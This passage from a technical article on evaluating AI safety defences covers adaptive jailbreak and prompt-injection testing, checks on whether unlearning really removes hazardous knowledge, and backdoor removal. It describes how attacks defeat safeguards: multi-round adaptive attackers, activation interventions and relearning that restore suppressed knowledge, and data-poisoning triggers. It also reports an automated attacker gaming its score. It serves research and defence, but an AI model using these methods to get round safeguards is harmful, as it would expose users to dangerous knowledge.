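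Human attackers are slow, expensive and uneven in skill, but they can work out what a defence is meant to do and invent attacks that no automated search was programmed to look for. In one set of cases, the participants in a public competition collectively succeeded on all of them, while automated search succeeded on 69%. Nasr and colleagues advise developers to spend some time attacking their own defence by hand, since developers are often best placed to find its weaknesses. They also want companies to tell human red-teamers about every defence in the system.

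The newest option is to have AI agents design the attack. In *Claudini* (2026), agents started from more than 30 published attack methods and wrote improved ones, largely on their own. Against a model that screens requests for danger, the best new method succeeded on up to 80% of harmful requests that the agents had not seen, compared with less than 50% for the existing methods. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the best new method succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the existing methods. The paper proposes attacks by such agents as the minimum test for a defence.

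That seems a reasonable minimum for developers, who have the access to model weights that these attacks need. It would be better than running an old attack program unchanged. But the researchers set the goal, and the agents improved methods for reaching it, so someone still has to work out what a defence relies on and choose a goal to match.

### Set the budget and a stopping rule

The budget has to cover both the development of the attack and the number of attempts at each test case. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* gives all the attack techniques in a category the same number of queries to the target because real attackers pay for queries and risk detection when they send many suspicious ones. A fixed number also keeps comparisons fair. The success rate for one attempt and the success rate for the best of many attempts are not interchangeable.

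Repetition helps an attacker because a language model's answers vary. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. CAISI measured the effect on five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt. For 25 attempts, the formula gives

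$$1-(1-0.57)^{25} = 1-0.43^{25} \approx 1-7\times 10^{-10},$$

which is almost 100%. CAISI measured 80%.

The gap shows how much the tasks differed. Suppose an attack succeeded 71% of the time on each of four tasks and never on the fifth. The average success rate for one attempt would be 57%. After 25 attempts it would be 80%, because success on the first four would be nearly certain and the fifth would still be impossible. CAISI's tasks need not have divided so neatly, but at least one must have had a success rate below 10% per attempt. A task with a 10% rate has a 93% chance of at least one success in 25 attempts, so if all five had been at least that easy, the average would have been 93% or more.

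The calculation should therefore use the success rate *p*<sub>*i*</sub> of each of the *n* tasks and take the average last:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k, \qquad \bar p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i .$$

The two sides are equal for a single attempt, or if all tasks are equally hard. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which Narisetty and colleagues quote, follow a similar pattern. Attackers who planted instructions for a coding agent succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, so a tester who stops at one attempt will badly understate the risk. Extrapolating from the single-attempt average with the formula for equally hard cases would overstate it, giving 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

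A determined attacker also learns from failed attempts. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much this matters with a benchmark of 21 scenarios. In each, one language model tries to get another to break the rules of its task, for example by revealing a password or accepting a forged instruction. Three models each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker saw the results of its earlier rounds, while the defender started each round afresh.

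| Defending model | Attacker succeeds in the first round | Attacker succeeds within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A one-round test would have found almost nothing. To see whether the extra attempts alone explained the difference, the researchers gave attackers 15 attempts on three scenarios, either with or without a record of earlier attempts. Attackers with the record won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers without it won none of 36. The difference, at least on these scenarios, came from learning from failed attempts.

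In another experiment, the attacker won 31 of 54 contests when the defender started afresh each round, and 17 of 54 when the defender kept the earlier rounds in its conversation. The threat model should therefore specify whether an attacker can open a new conversation after each refusal.

Jain and colleagues also report that their three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best single attacker. This is weaker evidence for using several attackers than it seems, because the three together had three times as many contests as any one of them. No two successful inputs were identical, so the combined figure is the sum of their successes. One attacker given three times as many contests might have found as many. A better reason to use several attackers is that different attackers miss different attacks. Language models, for instance, refuse to write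 some attacks that people are willing to try.

The computing budget limited the contests to 15 rounds, and the success rate was still rising when they ended, so a more patient attacker would have achieved higher rates than those in the table. A tester can reasonably stop when the attacker has used up everything the threat model allows, or when success has levelled off for several different attackers. In the second case, each attacker should first have passed a check, such as finding the planted weaknesses that Zimmermann and colleagues used. A long run of early failures is a poor reason to stop, as the late breakthrough against Data Sentinel shows. If the money runs out before either point, the tester should publish the curve of success against budget, so that readers can see whether it was still rising.

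### Hold out test cases

Whether an attack has to work on unfamiliar cases depends on the attacker. Someone who wants a chatbot to answer one harmful question can keep working on that question, and the tester should do the same. But an attacker who plants instructions in an email usually doesn't know what the user will ask the agent to do, so the attack has to work on tasks the attacker hasn't practised on. To test this, the tester needs to set some tasks aside while developing the attack.

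CAISI randomly selected some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on those tasks, then tried them on the held-out tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The model had resisted the existing attacks much better than its predecessor did, so a developer who tested only with those attacks would have concluded that hijacking was becoming a minor problem.

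The new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking environments, which the red team had not designed them for. An attacker may therefore need to know little about an agent's environment. That is more worrying than the 81% alone, because a developer might have counted on attackers lacking that knowledge.

Attacks that beat one model work less often against others. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences of inputs. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% against the other two. This is one reason static evaluations overstate how robust new models are.

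Developers should hold out attacks as well as tasks, so that they don't train a defence on the attacks they later test it with. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes testing with held-out attacks, which shows whether a defence generalises across a stated range of attacks, from testing with a fresh adaptive attack, which shows whether the defence has changed where the system is vulnerable. A defence can do well against held-out attacks and still have introduced a new weakness.

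### Check the grader by hand

For some goals, a simple program can determine whether an attack succeeded, for example by checking whether the agent sent the email. For harmful text, most researchers use a judge, which is another model that decides whether the output is harmful. Two figures describe a judge's quality: precision, the share of the outputs it flags that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful outputs that it flags.

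*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several judges with the majority votes of human readers on 596 outputs. A classifier built for the purpose had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general-purpose language models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. From these figures we can work out how far each judge would miscount, since on any one set of outputs

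$$\text{reported rate} = \text{true rate}\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} .$$

The classifier counted about 17% more harmful outputs than the human readers did. The language model with the lowest recall counted less than a tenth as many. A developer who used that model as the judge could report a very low attack success rate for a defence that hardly worked.

The formula for repeated attempts also applies to the judge's mistakes, so false alarms become more likely with more attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one apparent success even if the model never produces anything harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an attack that samples a very large number of responses. On one model, it looked like the strongest attack tested, but it was the weakest after the researchers corrected for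 the judge's precision.

Using 6,642 human labels, the same paper found that four widely used judges did little better than chance on average. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because they often agreed on the wrong answer. These results probably understate how accurate judges are in general, because people labelled only outputs that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. That leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But an attack success rate depends on how judges classify the flagged outputs.

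The paper recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision and collecting several flagged outputs for each test case before counting that case as broken. If the judge also misses many harmful outputs, the tester should divide the rate by the judge's recall as well. The tester should measure both precision and recall on a hand-labelled sample from the test itself, including outputs the judge did not flag.

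Automated attackers make checking by hand even more important, because they optimise whatever the score rewards. In one test by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker was supposed to make a model output a chosen phrase. It repeated a string many times, which made the model likely to echo it. This earned a high score but revealed little about the defence. The researchers checked every reported success by hand to make sure none depended on flaws in the scoring.

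### Report the results and limit the claim

An average success rate can hide the results that matter most. CAISI recommends reporting each malicious task separately, because a low success rate for stealing files may be more serious than a high one for sending a harmless email. Averaging across scenarios can also make models with different weaknesses look alike. In a larger repeat of two of their scenarios, Jain and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave away a password in 30 of 60 contests, while GPT-5.4 did so in 6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3. When the attacker forged a reviewer's decision, Gemini accepted it in 26 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in 1 and Opus in none.

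A defence's effect can also differ between scenarios. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defending model to trust its original task over later additions that contradict it. Attackers' wins over six scenarios fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. In the forged-review scenario they fell from 13 to 0 out of 45, but in the password scenario they stayed at 18 out of 45. A developer who looked only at the total might recommend the paragraph to someone whose main worry is stolen passwords.

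A report should also warn readers when a result rests on few trials. If an attack fails in all of 15 independent contests, its true success rate could still be as high as about 18%, at 95% confidence. With 60 failures out of 60, the limit is about 5%. Both limits apply only to the attack that the tester ran, and a better attack could exceed them.

Reporting a defence that held is harder than reporting one that broke. Narisetty and colleagues found that Progent reduced the average success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. Their own adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. An attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on the standard attacks, so the lower figure is probably due to chance or to a weak adaptive attack. The researchers describe their test as one small data point, from a weak model and a single handmade attack, and name a stronger white-box attack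 that they did not run. They conclude that the result is consistent with rule-checkers being harder to beat than detectors, but does not establish it.

When a defence fails the adaptive test, the developer can still make a narrower claim, but should state its limit alongside it. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* presents a detector that missed every attack in its developers' own adaptive test. The developers had expected it to fail, and they point out that an attacker who took the detector's score into account would do at least as well. They therefore limit their claim to inputs from people who aren't adapting to the detector. This is a fair way to report such a result, except that the failure appears in an appendix and the abstract doesn't mention it.

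Sometimes the tester cannot run an adaptive attack on every defence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* identifies the one defence for which an adaptive attack did not fit within the budget, and reports its figure separately.

The report should also show which part of the system stopped the attacks. When a defended system refuses a request, either the filter has blocked it or the model behind the filter has declined by itself. Most published results add the two together and credit the defence with the total. Zhang and colleagues separated them without running anything new. A filter that blocks a request returns a fixed message, and the model never sees the request. The tester can therefore count exact copies of that message and then use a judge to count the model's own refusals among the remaining responses. The filter's share of the refusals is

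$$\text{filter's share}=\frac{\text{filter blocks}}{\text{filter blocks}+\text{model refusals}} .$$

They calculated this share for one text filter in front of two models, using 100 harmful requests for each combination of model and disguise.

| What the filter read | Filter blocks | Model refusals | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | all | 0% |
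| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The situation in the last row cannot happen in real use, because an attacker who disguises a request does not also send the plain version. It happens in tests because some testing software stores only one version of each request and passes it to every part of the defence. Zhang and colleagues found the same flaw in the design of four other published testing programs. For a different defence, the largest measured benefit fell from 63 percentage points to 3 once the defence could read only what the attacker had sent.

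To measure how much harm the filter prevents, the tester has to run the same attacks without it. The filter's share does not measure this, since the model might have refused the same requests anyway. Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison on a model that readily answered harmful requests in images. Attacks succeeded 60% of the time with no filter, 59% with one text filter, 61% with another, and 2% with a filter that could read images.

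## Testing whether unlearning has removed knowledge

Much of the early interest in unlearning, the removal of chosen knowledge from a trained model, came from privacy law. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, cites the European Union's GDPR, which lets people ask for the deletion of their personal data. Safety researchers hope to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. A model trained to refuse still contains the knowledge, so a jailbreak can extract it. If the knowledge were gone, attackers could not extract it, even if they had downloaded the weights. Some researchers also use unlearning to remove backdoors.

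Removing a capability is probably harder than removing data. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model may rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge it has kept. Even so, the first step is to test whether the targeted knowledge is gone.

The usual ideal is a model that developers retrain from scratch without the unwanted data. Ren and colleagues write *p*\* for the output probabilities of that ideal model, and define unlearning as the search for the closest match among the models a method can produce:

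$$p_u=\operatorname*{arg\,min}_{p\in\mathcal P} D(p,p^*)$$

where *D* measures the distance between two sets of output probabilities. This definition concerns only outputs. Two models can give the same answers and still differ in what a little extra training would bring out. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, use a stricter ideal, which they take from Deeb and Roger (2024): the weights themselves should contain almost no information about the forgotten data. A method can come close to the first ideal and miss the second completely.

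### RMU and its first tests

Li, Pan and colleagues introduced the WMDP benchmark and the RMU unlearning method together in 2024. WMDP measures hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, 1,273 on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) needs two collections of text. The forget set covers the dangerous topic, and the retain set covers knowledge the model should keep, such as general biology. As a model reads, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. RMU changes the weights around one chosen layer so that text from the forget set produces a meaningless representation there, while text from the retain set produces the same one as before:

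$$\mathcal L=\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\text{forget}}\sum_t\lVert h(t)-c\,u\rVert^2}_{\text{push towards a random vector}}+\alpha\,\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\text{retain}}\sum_t\lVert h(t)-h_0(t)\rVert^2}_{\text{stay as before}}$$

Here *h*(*t*) is the current representation of token *t*, *h*₀(*t*) the original one, *u* a fixed random direction, *c* its length, and α the weight given to preserving other knowledge. When the dangerous topic comes up, the later layers receive something like noise, and the model often writes gibberish. The formula doesn't require removing the knowledge from the weights, and Ren and colleagues classify RMU as a method that suppresses knowledge.

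*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes how RMU's developers tested the method. The model's accuracy on WMDP fell to roughly the level of guessing. Probes, which try to read an answer from the model's internal states, found little. GCG, a widely used attack that searches for text that will make a model answer, also failed.

The developers' claim was narrower than RMU's later reputation. They assumed an attacker with black-box access, and they reported that further training on the forget set easily undid the protection. Anyone who relied on RMU to protect a model with downloadable weights went beyond what the developers had claimed. The weak point in their tests was that they used GCG without adapting it to RMU.

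### Attacks designed for unlearning

Łucki and colleagues had white-box access to the unlearned model and, for some attacks, to the original model as well. A real attacker who had the original would have no need to attack the unlearned model, but the researchers were testing whether the knowledge was still in the weights. They counted unlearning as a failure if they could restore substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data that had little to do with the removed knowledge.

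The researchers tested the RMU version of the model Zephyr-7B that RMU's developers had released, and trained two other versions for comparison. They trained one with NPO, an unlearning method that makes the forget set's content less probable, and the other with DPO, a standard form of safety training, to make it prefer refusals on the WMDP topics. DPO isn't designed to remove knowledge, so the comparison shows what unlearning adds to ordinary refusal training. The researchers counted whichever of the four answer letters the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so that refusals couldn't hide knowledge.

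The table gives accuracy on the biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4%.

| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from internal layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Further training on ten retain-set samples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Intervention on activations alone | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Adapted search for an input text | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
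| Deleting selected weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

The share of the lost accuracy that an attack restores is

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{A_{\text{after attack}}-A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{unlearned}}}.$$

After further training on ten samples, this is 92% for RMU, 80% for refusal training and 66% for NPO. The samples came from outside the removed topic, and so few could not have taught the model the answers to more than a thousand questions. With 1,000 samples, all three versions recovered fully.

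For the intervention on activations, the researchers compared the internal states of the original and unlearned models on the dangerous topic and found the main direction in which they differed at each layer. They cancelled that direction while the model ran, without changing any weights. The model unlearned with RMU then did as well as the original. An earlier attack that cancelled the same direction at every layer had reached only 54.2%, which a tester might have taken as a sign that part of the knowledge was gone.

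The search for an input text shows most clearly why the original test missed the weakness. Łucki and colleagues warn that RMU's noise disrupts standard GCG, so GCG's failure is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Gradient-masking defences for image classifiers had produced the same false reassurance. The adapted attack tried to stop the model from recognising the dangerous topic, so that RMU would never add its noise. The researchers developed the text on six questions, and it raised accuracy across the benchmark from 29.9% to 53.9%. They needed the weights to find it, but the result still bears on RMU's black-box claim, because anyone who can prompt the model could use such a text once someone has published it.

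RMU beat refusal training in one of the five tests, which involved reading answers from the model's internal layers and resembles the probes RMU's developers had used. In the other four, the attacks recovered more knowledge from the RMU model than from the refusal-trained one. However, RMU did less damage to the model. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, the original scored 58.1%, RMU 57.1%, NPO 52.1% and refusal training 49.7%. Łucki and colleagues trained the NPO and refusal models themselves, so better settings might narrow that difference.

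A restored multiple-choice score also doesn't show that the model can help an attacker. With the adapted input text, the model unlearned with RMU could again hold a conversation about WMDP questions, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. Some of the texts that worked best on the benchmark restored most of the score but left the model unable to converse. The results refute the claim that the knowledge is gone, but they don't measure how useful the attacked model would be to someone planning harm.

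### Why fast relearning suggests hidden knowledge

In a relearning test, the tester trains the unlearned model a little further and measures how quickly the removed knowledge returns. Any knowledge left in the model should speed up relearning, just as a person who once spoke a language usually picks it up faster than a beginner. Any model can learn a fact it is taught, so the return alone doesn't show that the knowledge was still there. But if the knowledge returns much faster than in ordinary learning, or if the model also recovers facts missing from the new training data, this suggests that unlearning had only hidden it.

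How much the test can show depends on the choice of training data. Some early studies gave the model further training on text that contained the answers. In one, researchers trained it on the first three Harry Potter books and then asked questions such as who Harry's friends were. A right answer could have come from the new training rather than from knowledge that survived unlearning.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, avoided this by leaving the answers out of the retraining data. In one experiment, they trained a model on Harry Potter material, applied unlearning to remove it, and then retrained the model on sentences from the same material that contained neither "Hermione" nor "Granger". After light unlearning, the retrained model could again supply the name more than 70% of the time. Longer unlearning made the name harder to recover.

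Hu and colleagues also tried the method on WMDP, using general paragraphs based on public articles that did not answer the test questions. GPT-4 scored the model's free-text answers from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. Its average fell to 1.67 after unlearning by gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse, and rose to 5.2 after relearning. Part of that rise may be recovered fluency, because the unlearned model had produced broken text and the scores measured how relevant an answer was. When the model had been unlearned with RMU instead, they could easily restore its multiple-choice answers, but not its ability to complete sentences.

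In their most revealing experiment, they trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared a set number of times. They made the model unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair, then trained it on new text that always stopped at "Anthony" and never contained "Mark".

| Times the pair appeared in the original training | Pair returns after 17 relearning steps |
|---|---|
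| 7 | 100% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 1 | 0% |

The relearning text was of the same kind each time, but the model had learned the pair more firmly in some cases than in others before unlearning. The returned name must therefore have come mainly from the original training. Unlearning had made each name less probable but had left the link between them in place. In a related test, even further training on gibberish brought the pair back 9% of the time, compared with 0% without further training.

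Deeb and Roger designed a version of the test that works for any collection of separate facts. The tester divides the facts into two groups, *T* and *V*, chosen so that knowing one group helps as little as possible with the other. The developer unlearns both. The attacker then trains the model on *T*, and the tester measures its accuracy on *V*. Xiao and colleagues report that, in Deeb and Roger's evaluation, the attacker recovered more than 88% of the knowledge that leading unlearning methods had removed. This attacker is stronger than the one with ten samples because *T* comes from the unlearned topic, but it still doesn't have the answers to *V*.

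### When the attack supplies the answers

A strong enough attack can make a model produce an answer it never knew, and this problem is clearest with soft-token attacks. Ordinary prompts consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which the model converts into lists of numbers. An attacker with white-box access can enter any numbers directly and adjust them until the model gives the desired output. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) includes such attacks among the probes that unlearning should survive.

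The result can mislead because a soft token can hold enough information to contain the test answers itself. In a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, each token becomes a list of 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits per number, one soft token can hold 65,536 bits. The answer key to WMDP's 1,273 biology questions takes two bits per question, or 2,546 bits, and would fit 25 times over. Twenty ordinary tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 hold only about 300 bits, which is too few for the key. An attacker using a soft token would still have to find numbers that make the model output the key.

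One safeguard is to develop the attack on some questions and test it on others, so that the attack cannot contain the answers to the test questions. But the model might still learn something general from the attack, such as the style of the test or background facts that make the right option easier to guess.

The more complete answer is to run the same attack on a model that never saw the data. This control model should match the unlearned one in size, design and general training. The tester should also repeat the whole search on it with the same budget, since an input or a set of numbers found for one model may not work on another. The knowledge that the attack uncovered, as opposed to supplied, is then roughly

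$$\text{uncovered}=A_{\text{unlearned, attacked}}-A_{\text{never saw the data, attacked}} .$$

Suppose an attack raises an unlearned model's score from 27% to 62%. If the same attack raises the control model's score from 27% to 60%, the attack taught nearly everything, and the tester learns little about unlearning. If the control rises only to 31%, the knowledge behind the remaining gap of about 31 percentage points must have been in the unlearned model's weights. In a relearning test, the tester compares the two models after each amount of training, because both will reach the same score with enough training on the right texts.

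Even without such a control, the objection is fairly weak against Łucki and colleagues' results. Deleting 0.9% of a model's weights is unlikely to teach it biology, and their adapted input text worked on far more questions than the six they had used to develop it. The control matters more for tests that train on the forgotten topic. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, a model unlearned by gradient ascent scored 69.0% on held-out biology questions after relearning, while the original had scored 64.0%. The extra five points cannot be recovered knowledge, but they may be noise or a sign that training on *T* also helps with *V*.

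### Methods built to withstand relearning

Developers have responded by designing unlearning methods with relearning in mind. Xiao and colleagues begin with an explanation of why knowledge returns so quickly. A model's internal representations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along thousands of others. The unlearning methods they examined mostly changed the few dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. In their simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction *k* is

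$$\text{recovery}_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where σ²ₖ is the variance along that direction, *T* the number of training steps and *c* a constant. If *c*σ²ₖ*T* equals 3 for a dominant direction, relearning reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of that variance, it reverses 3%.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the calculation, so that unlearning has to change the others. They combined it with existing methods and tested it with Deeb and Roger's split, training on 80% of the facts and testing on the remaining 20%. One of those methods, MLP Breaking, makes the outputs of certain layers as different as possible from the originals. CIR, from 2025, filters dominant directions out of each weight update. SAM looks for weights that can change slightly without undoing the unlearning.

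| Method (Llama-3.1-8B) | Biology: before relearning | Biology: after | Cybersecurity: before relearning | Cybersecurity: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 25.9% | 66.7% | 23.9% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 25.9% | 31.4% | 26.2% | 28.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

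The original model scored 64.0% on biology and 57.6% on cybersecurity. Each score is the average probability the model gave to the right answer, so these scores are not directly comparable with those of Łucki and colleagues.

The methods in the last three rows are a real advance. They withstand up to 100 passes of retraining on most of the forgotten facts, even though the researchers counted the highest smoothed score during that training. General knowledge barely suffered, with MMLU scores between 64.5% and 65.3%, compared with 65.1% for the original model. Most of the improvement came from CIR. MCU's further gain on biology is 3.3 points, which is about one question, since the held-out fifth of the 144 biology questions contains only about 29. On cybersecurity, the combination with SAM did better than the one with MCU. On another model, Qwen3-8B, relearning raised cybersecurity accuracy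 from 29.0% to 36.4% even with MCU.

NPO's ranking shows the risk of judging a method by one attack. NPO resisted further training best when Łucki and colleagues used ten samples from outside the topic, but it did worst here, where the attacker trained for much longer on the topic itself. The two studies also used different models.

Xiao and colleagues chose MCU's main setting, the number of directions to remove, partly based on accuracy after relearning, so they tuned the defence on the attack they used to evaluate it. This probably had only a small effect, because removing anywhere from 4 to 32 directions left biology accuracy between 24.2% and 26.4%. Removing only two left it at 36.7%.

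They also ran an attack in which the attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce its internal activations on *T*. Gradient ascent failed completely against this attack, with the cybersecurity score returning to 58.6%. The combination with MCU rose only from 25.8% to 28.7%. Training on the facts had brought the same combination to 31.6%, so the new attack was weaker in practice, at least on cybersecurity, although the researchers describe its attacker as strictly stronger. As with the adaptive attack on Progent, the attack may simply have been weak. Xiao and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, or whether compressing the model's weights revives the knowledge.

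Other recent methods protect against a narrower set of attackers. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) makes the model uncertain about each token of the forgotten text, but stops once the model is uncertain enough. The researchers tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Under two standard jailbreak prompts, a smaller Llama model that had unlearned with BLADE revealed forgotten answers 2 to 3% of the time, compared with 11 to 26% for RMU. BLADE also resisted reworded questions, tests of whether particular data had been in the training set, and GCG well. All of these attacks were generic, and GCG had already given a misleadingly good result for RMU.

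When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues trained the model on the forgotten data again, BLADE's overall score, which combines forgetting with general usefulness, fell by 69% on average. Its closest rival's score fell by 61%. They ran this test only once per setting. Some of the fall must come from the model learning the answers anew, since the attacker trained it on those answers. Giving the same training to the model TOFU supplies, which was retrained without the forgotten authors, would show how much of the fall this explains.

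Another approach assumes that the attacker will train the model and tries to slow that training. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, build on a standard result about gradient descent. Under idealised conditions, the squared distance to the attacker's goal after *t* steps is at most (1 − 1/κ)<sup>*t*</sup> times its starting value, where κ is the ratio of the error surface's greatest curvature to its least. Earlier defences tried to make κ very large. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this lowers only the guaranteed rate of progress, and the attacker may progress much faster. They therefore also flatten the surface around the released model, so that each harmful training step achieves little, and they report better resistance to relearning after unlearning.

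For image classifiers, a flat surface of this kind was a sign of gradient masking. Here the defence is meant to slow training, so the flatness is not a flaw in itself. But because of it, a test with one fixed training procedure could greatly overstate the protection. Nguyen and colleagues' threat model rightly lets the attacker choose the training settings within a budget.

Shankar and colleagues reviewed work up to mid-2026 and concluded that no family of methods they covered meets the stricter standard of making a model equivalent to one retrained without the data. They also found that most published evaluations assume black-box access. They consider true forgetting the minimum useful defence for hazardous knowledge, whereas Ren and colleagues suggest that suppressing outputs may be enough. Much of this disagreement is about the threat model. Suppression may be adequate if users can only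 send messages to a model and the developer has tested it with adapted inputs, but it is a poor defence if the developer releases the weights or lets customers train the model further.

### Leaving the data out of training

A developer can also filter dangerous texts out of the data before training. If the filter works, the result is the kind of model that unlearning is meant to produce, with no hidden knowledge for relearning to restore. An attacker would have to teach the model the subject, which should take more data and training than restoring hidden knowledge.

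TOFU offers a small-scale comparison because its retrained model never saw the forgotten authors. When those authors made up 10% of the data, the retrained model gave the right answers an average probability of 0.116, and its own answers overlapped with them by 0.379 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that doesn't know an author can still write a plausible sentence that shares words with the right one. After unlearning with BLADE, the two figures were much lower, at 0.009 and 0.039, and the model sometimes replied with meaningless tokens, so anyone comparing it with the retrained model could tell that BLADE had altered what the model says about these authors.

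Toufikuzzaman and colleagues use a combined score that rewards this excess. BLADE gets 0.803 and the retrained model gets 0.677, so BLADE ranks above the model it is meant to imitate. A low score on forgotten questions therefore shows how strongly a method suppresses answers, not how closely the model resembles one that never learned them.

Filtering requires the developer to decide what is dangerous before training, and retraining a large model to correct a mistake is usually too expensive. A filter can miss dangerous texts, and removing too much may harm legitimate biology or security work. Barez and colleagues' point about rebuilding capabilities also applies to filtering, since a model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the harmless texts that remain. Filtering also cannot stop an attacker from training the model on the missing texts or pasting them into a prompt.

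Testers of a filtered model should therefore include an attacker who supplies the dangerous texts, and report how much training the model needs to reach a given level of skill. Developers who rely on unlearning can use filtering to make the control model they need. They can train two small models, one with the dangerous texts and one without, apply unlearning to the first, and run every attack on both. The comparison would show whether an attack uncovers knowledge that unlearning left in the model or teaches the model that knowledge, though results from small models may not carry over to large ones.

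## Testing whether a backdoor is gone

Unlearning usually targets knowledge that a model learned from ordinary text. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker planted, and the attacker may have prepared for attempts to remove it.

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which requires control over only a small part of the training data. To poison an image classifier, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small white square, to some of the training pictures and labels them "truck". The owner then trains a classifier that works normally on other pictures but labels pictures with the square "truck". An attacker who trains the model has more control over how it learns the backdoor, and can publish the model for other developers to build on. In federated learning, where many participants train copies of a shared model and send back their changes, a dishonest participant can send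 changes that add a backdoor.

A defence can try to detect the backdoor, either by finding the poisoned examples in the data or by inspecting the trained model. It can also try to remove the backdoor, usually by training the model further on clean data or by deleting suspicious parts of the network. Researchers generally judge removal by how accurate the model is on ordinary inputs and how often the original trigger still works afterwards.

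That success rate comes from a static test, because the tester fixed both the backdoor and the trigger before the defence ran. The test can also miss other inputs that trigger the same behaviour. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also drew harmful responses from backdoored language models. Some of those words might still work after a clean-up disables the original trigger.

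A fuller test has three steps. Someone who knows the defence plants the backdoor, the defender cleans the model, and someone who knows how it was cleaned tries to revive the behaviour. The threat model has to specify who could carry out the last step, but that step is informative even if no outsider can retrain the model. As with unlearned knowledge, a behaviour that returns unusually fast was probably still there in some form.

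### Poisoned images that do not stand out

Several defences assume that poisoned and clean pictures produce different lists of numbers in the classifier's last inner layer. The classifier recognises a real truck by features such as wheels, but it labels a poisoned picture of a cat "truck" only because of the trigger. The defender therefore trains a classifier on the suspect data, groups the pictures labelled "truck" by their lists of numbers, discards the group that looks out of place, and trains a new classifier on the rest.

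Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed that poisoned pictures formed a separate group under six published attacks. They then asked whether an attacker could prevent this while controlling only a small part of the data and none of the training. They designed two attacks meant to make the classifier consider the trigger and the picture's ordinary content together. One used a faint pattern across the whole picture, and the other small patches.

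The table shows how SPECTRE, the strongest of the four defences tested, performed on CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 mislabelled images, and the figures are averages over three runs.

| Attack | Success rate with no defence | Poisoned images SPECTRE removed | Success rate after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
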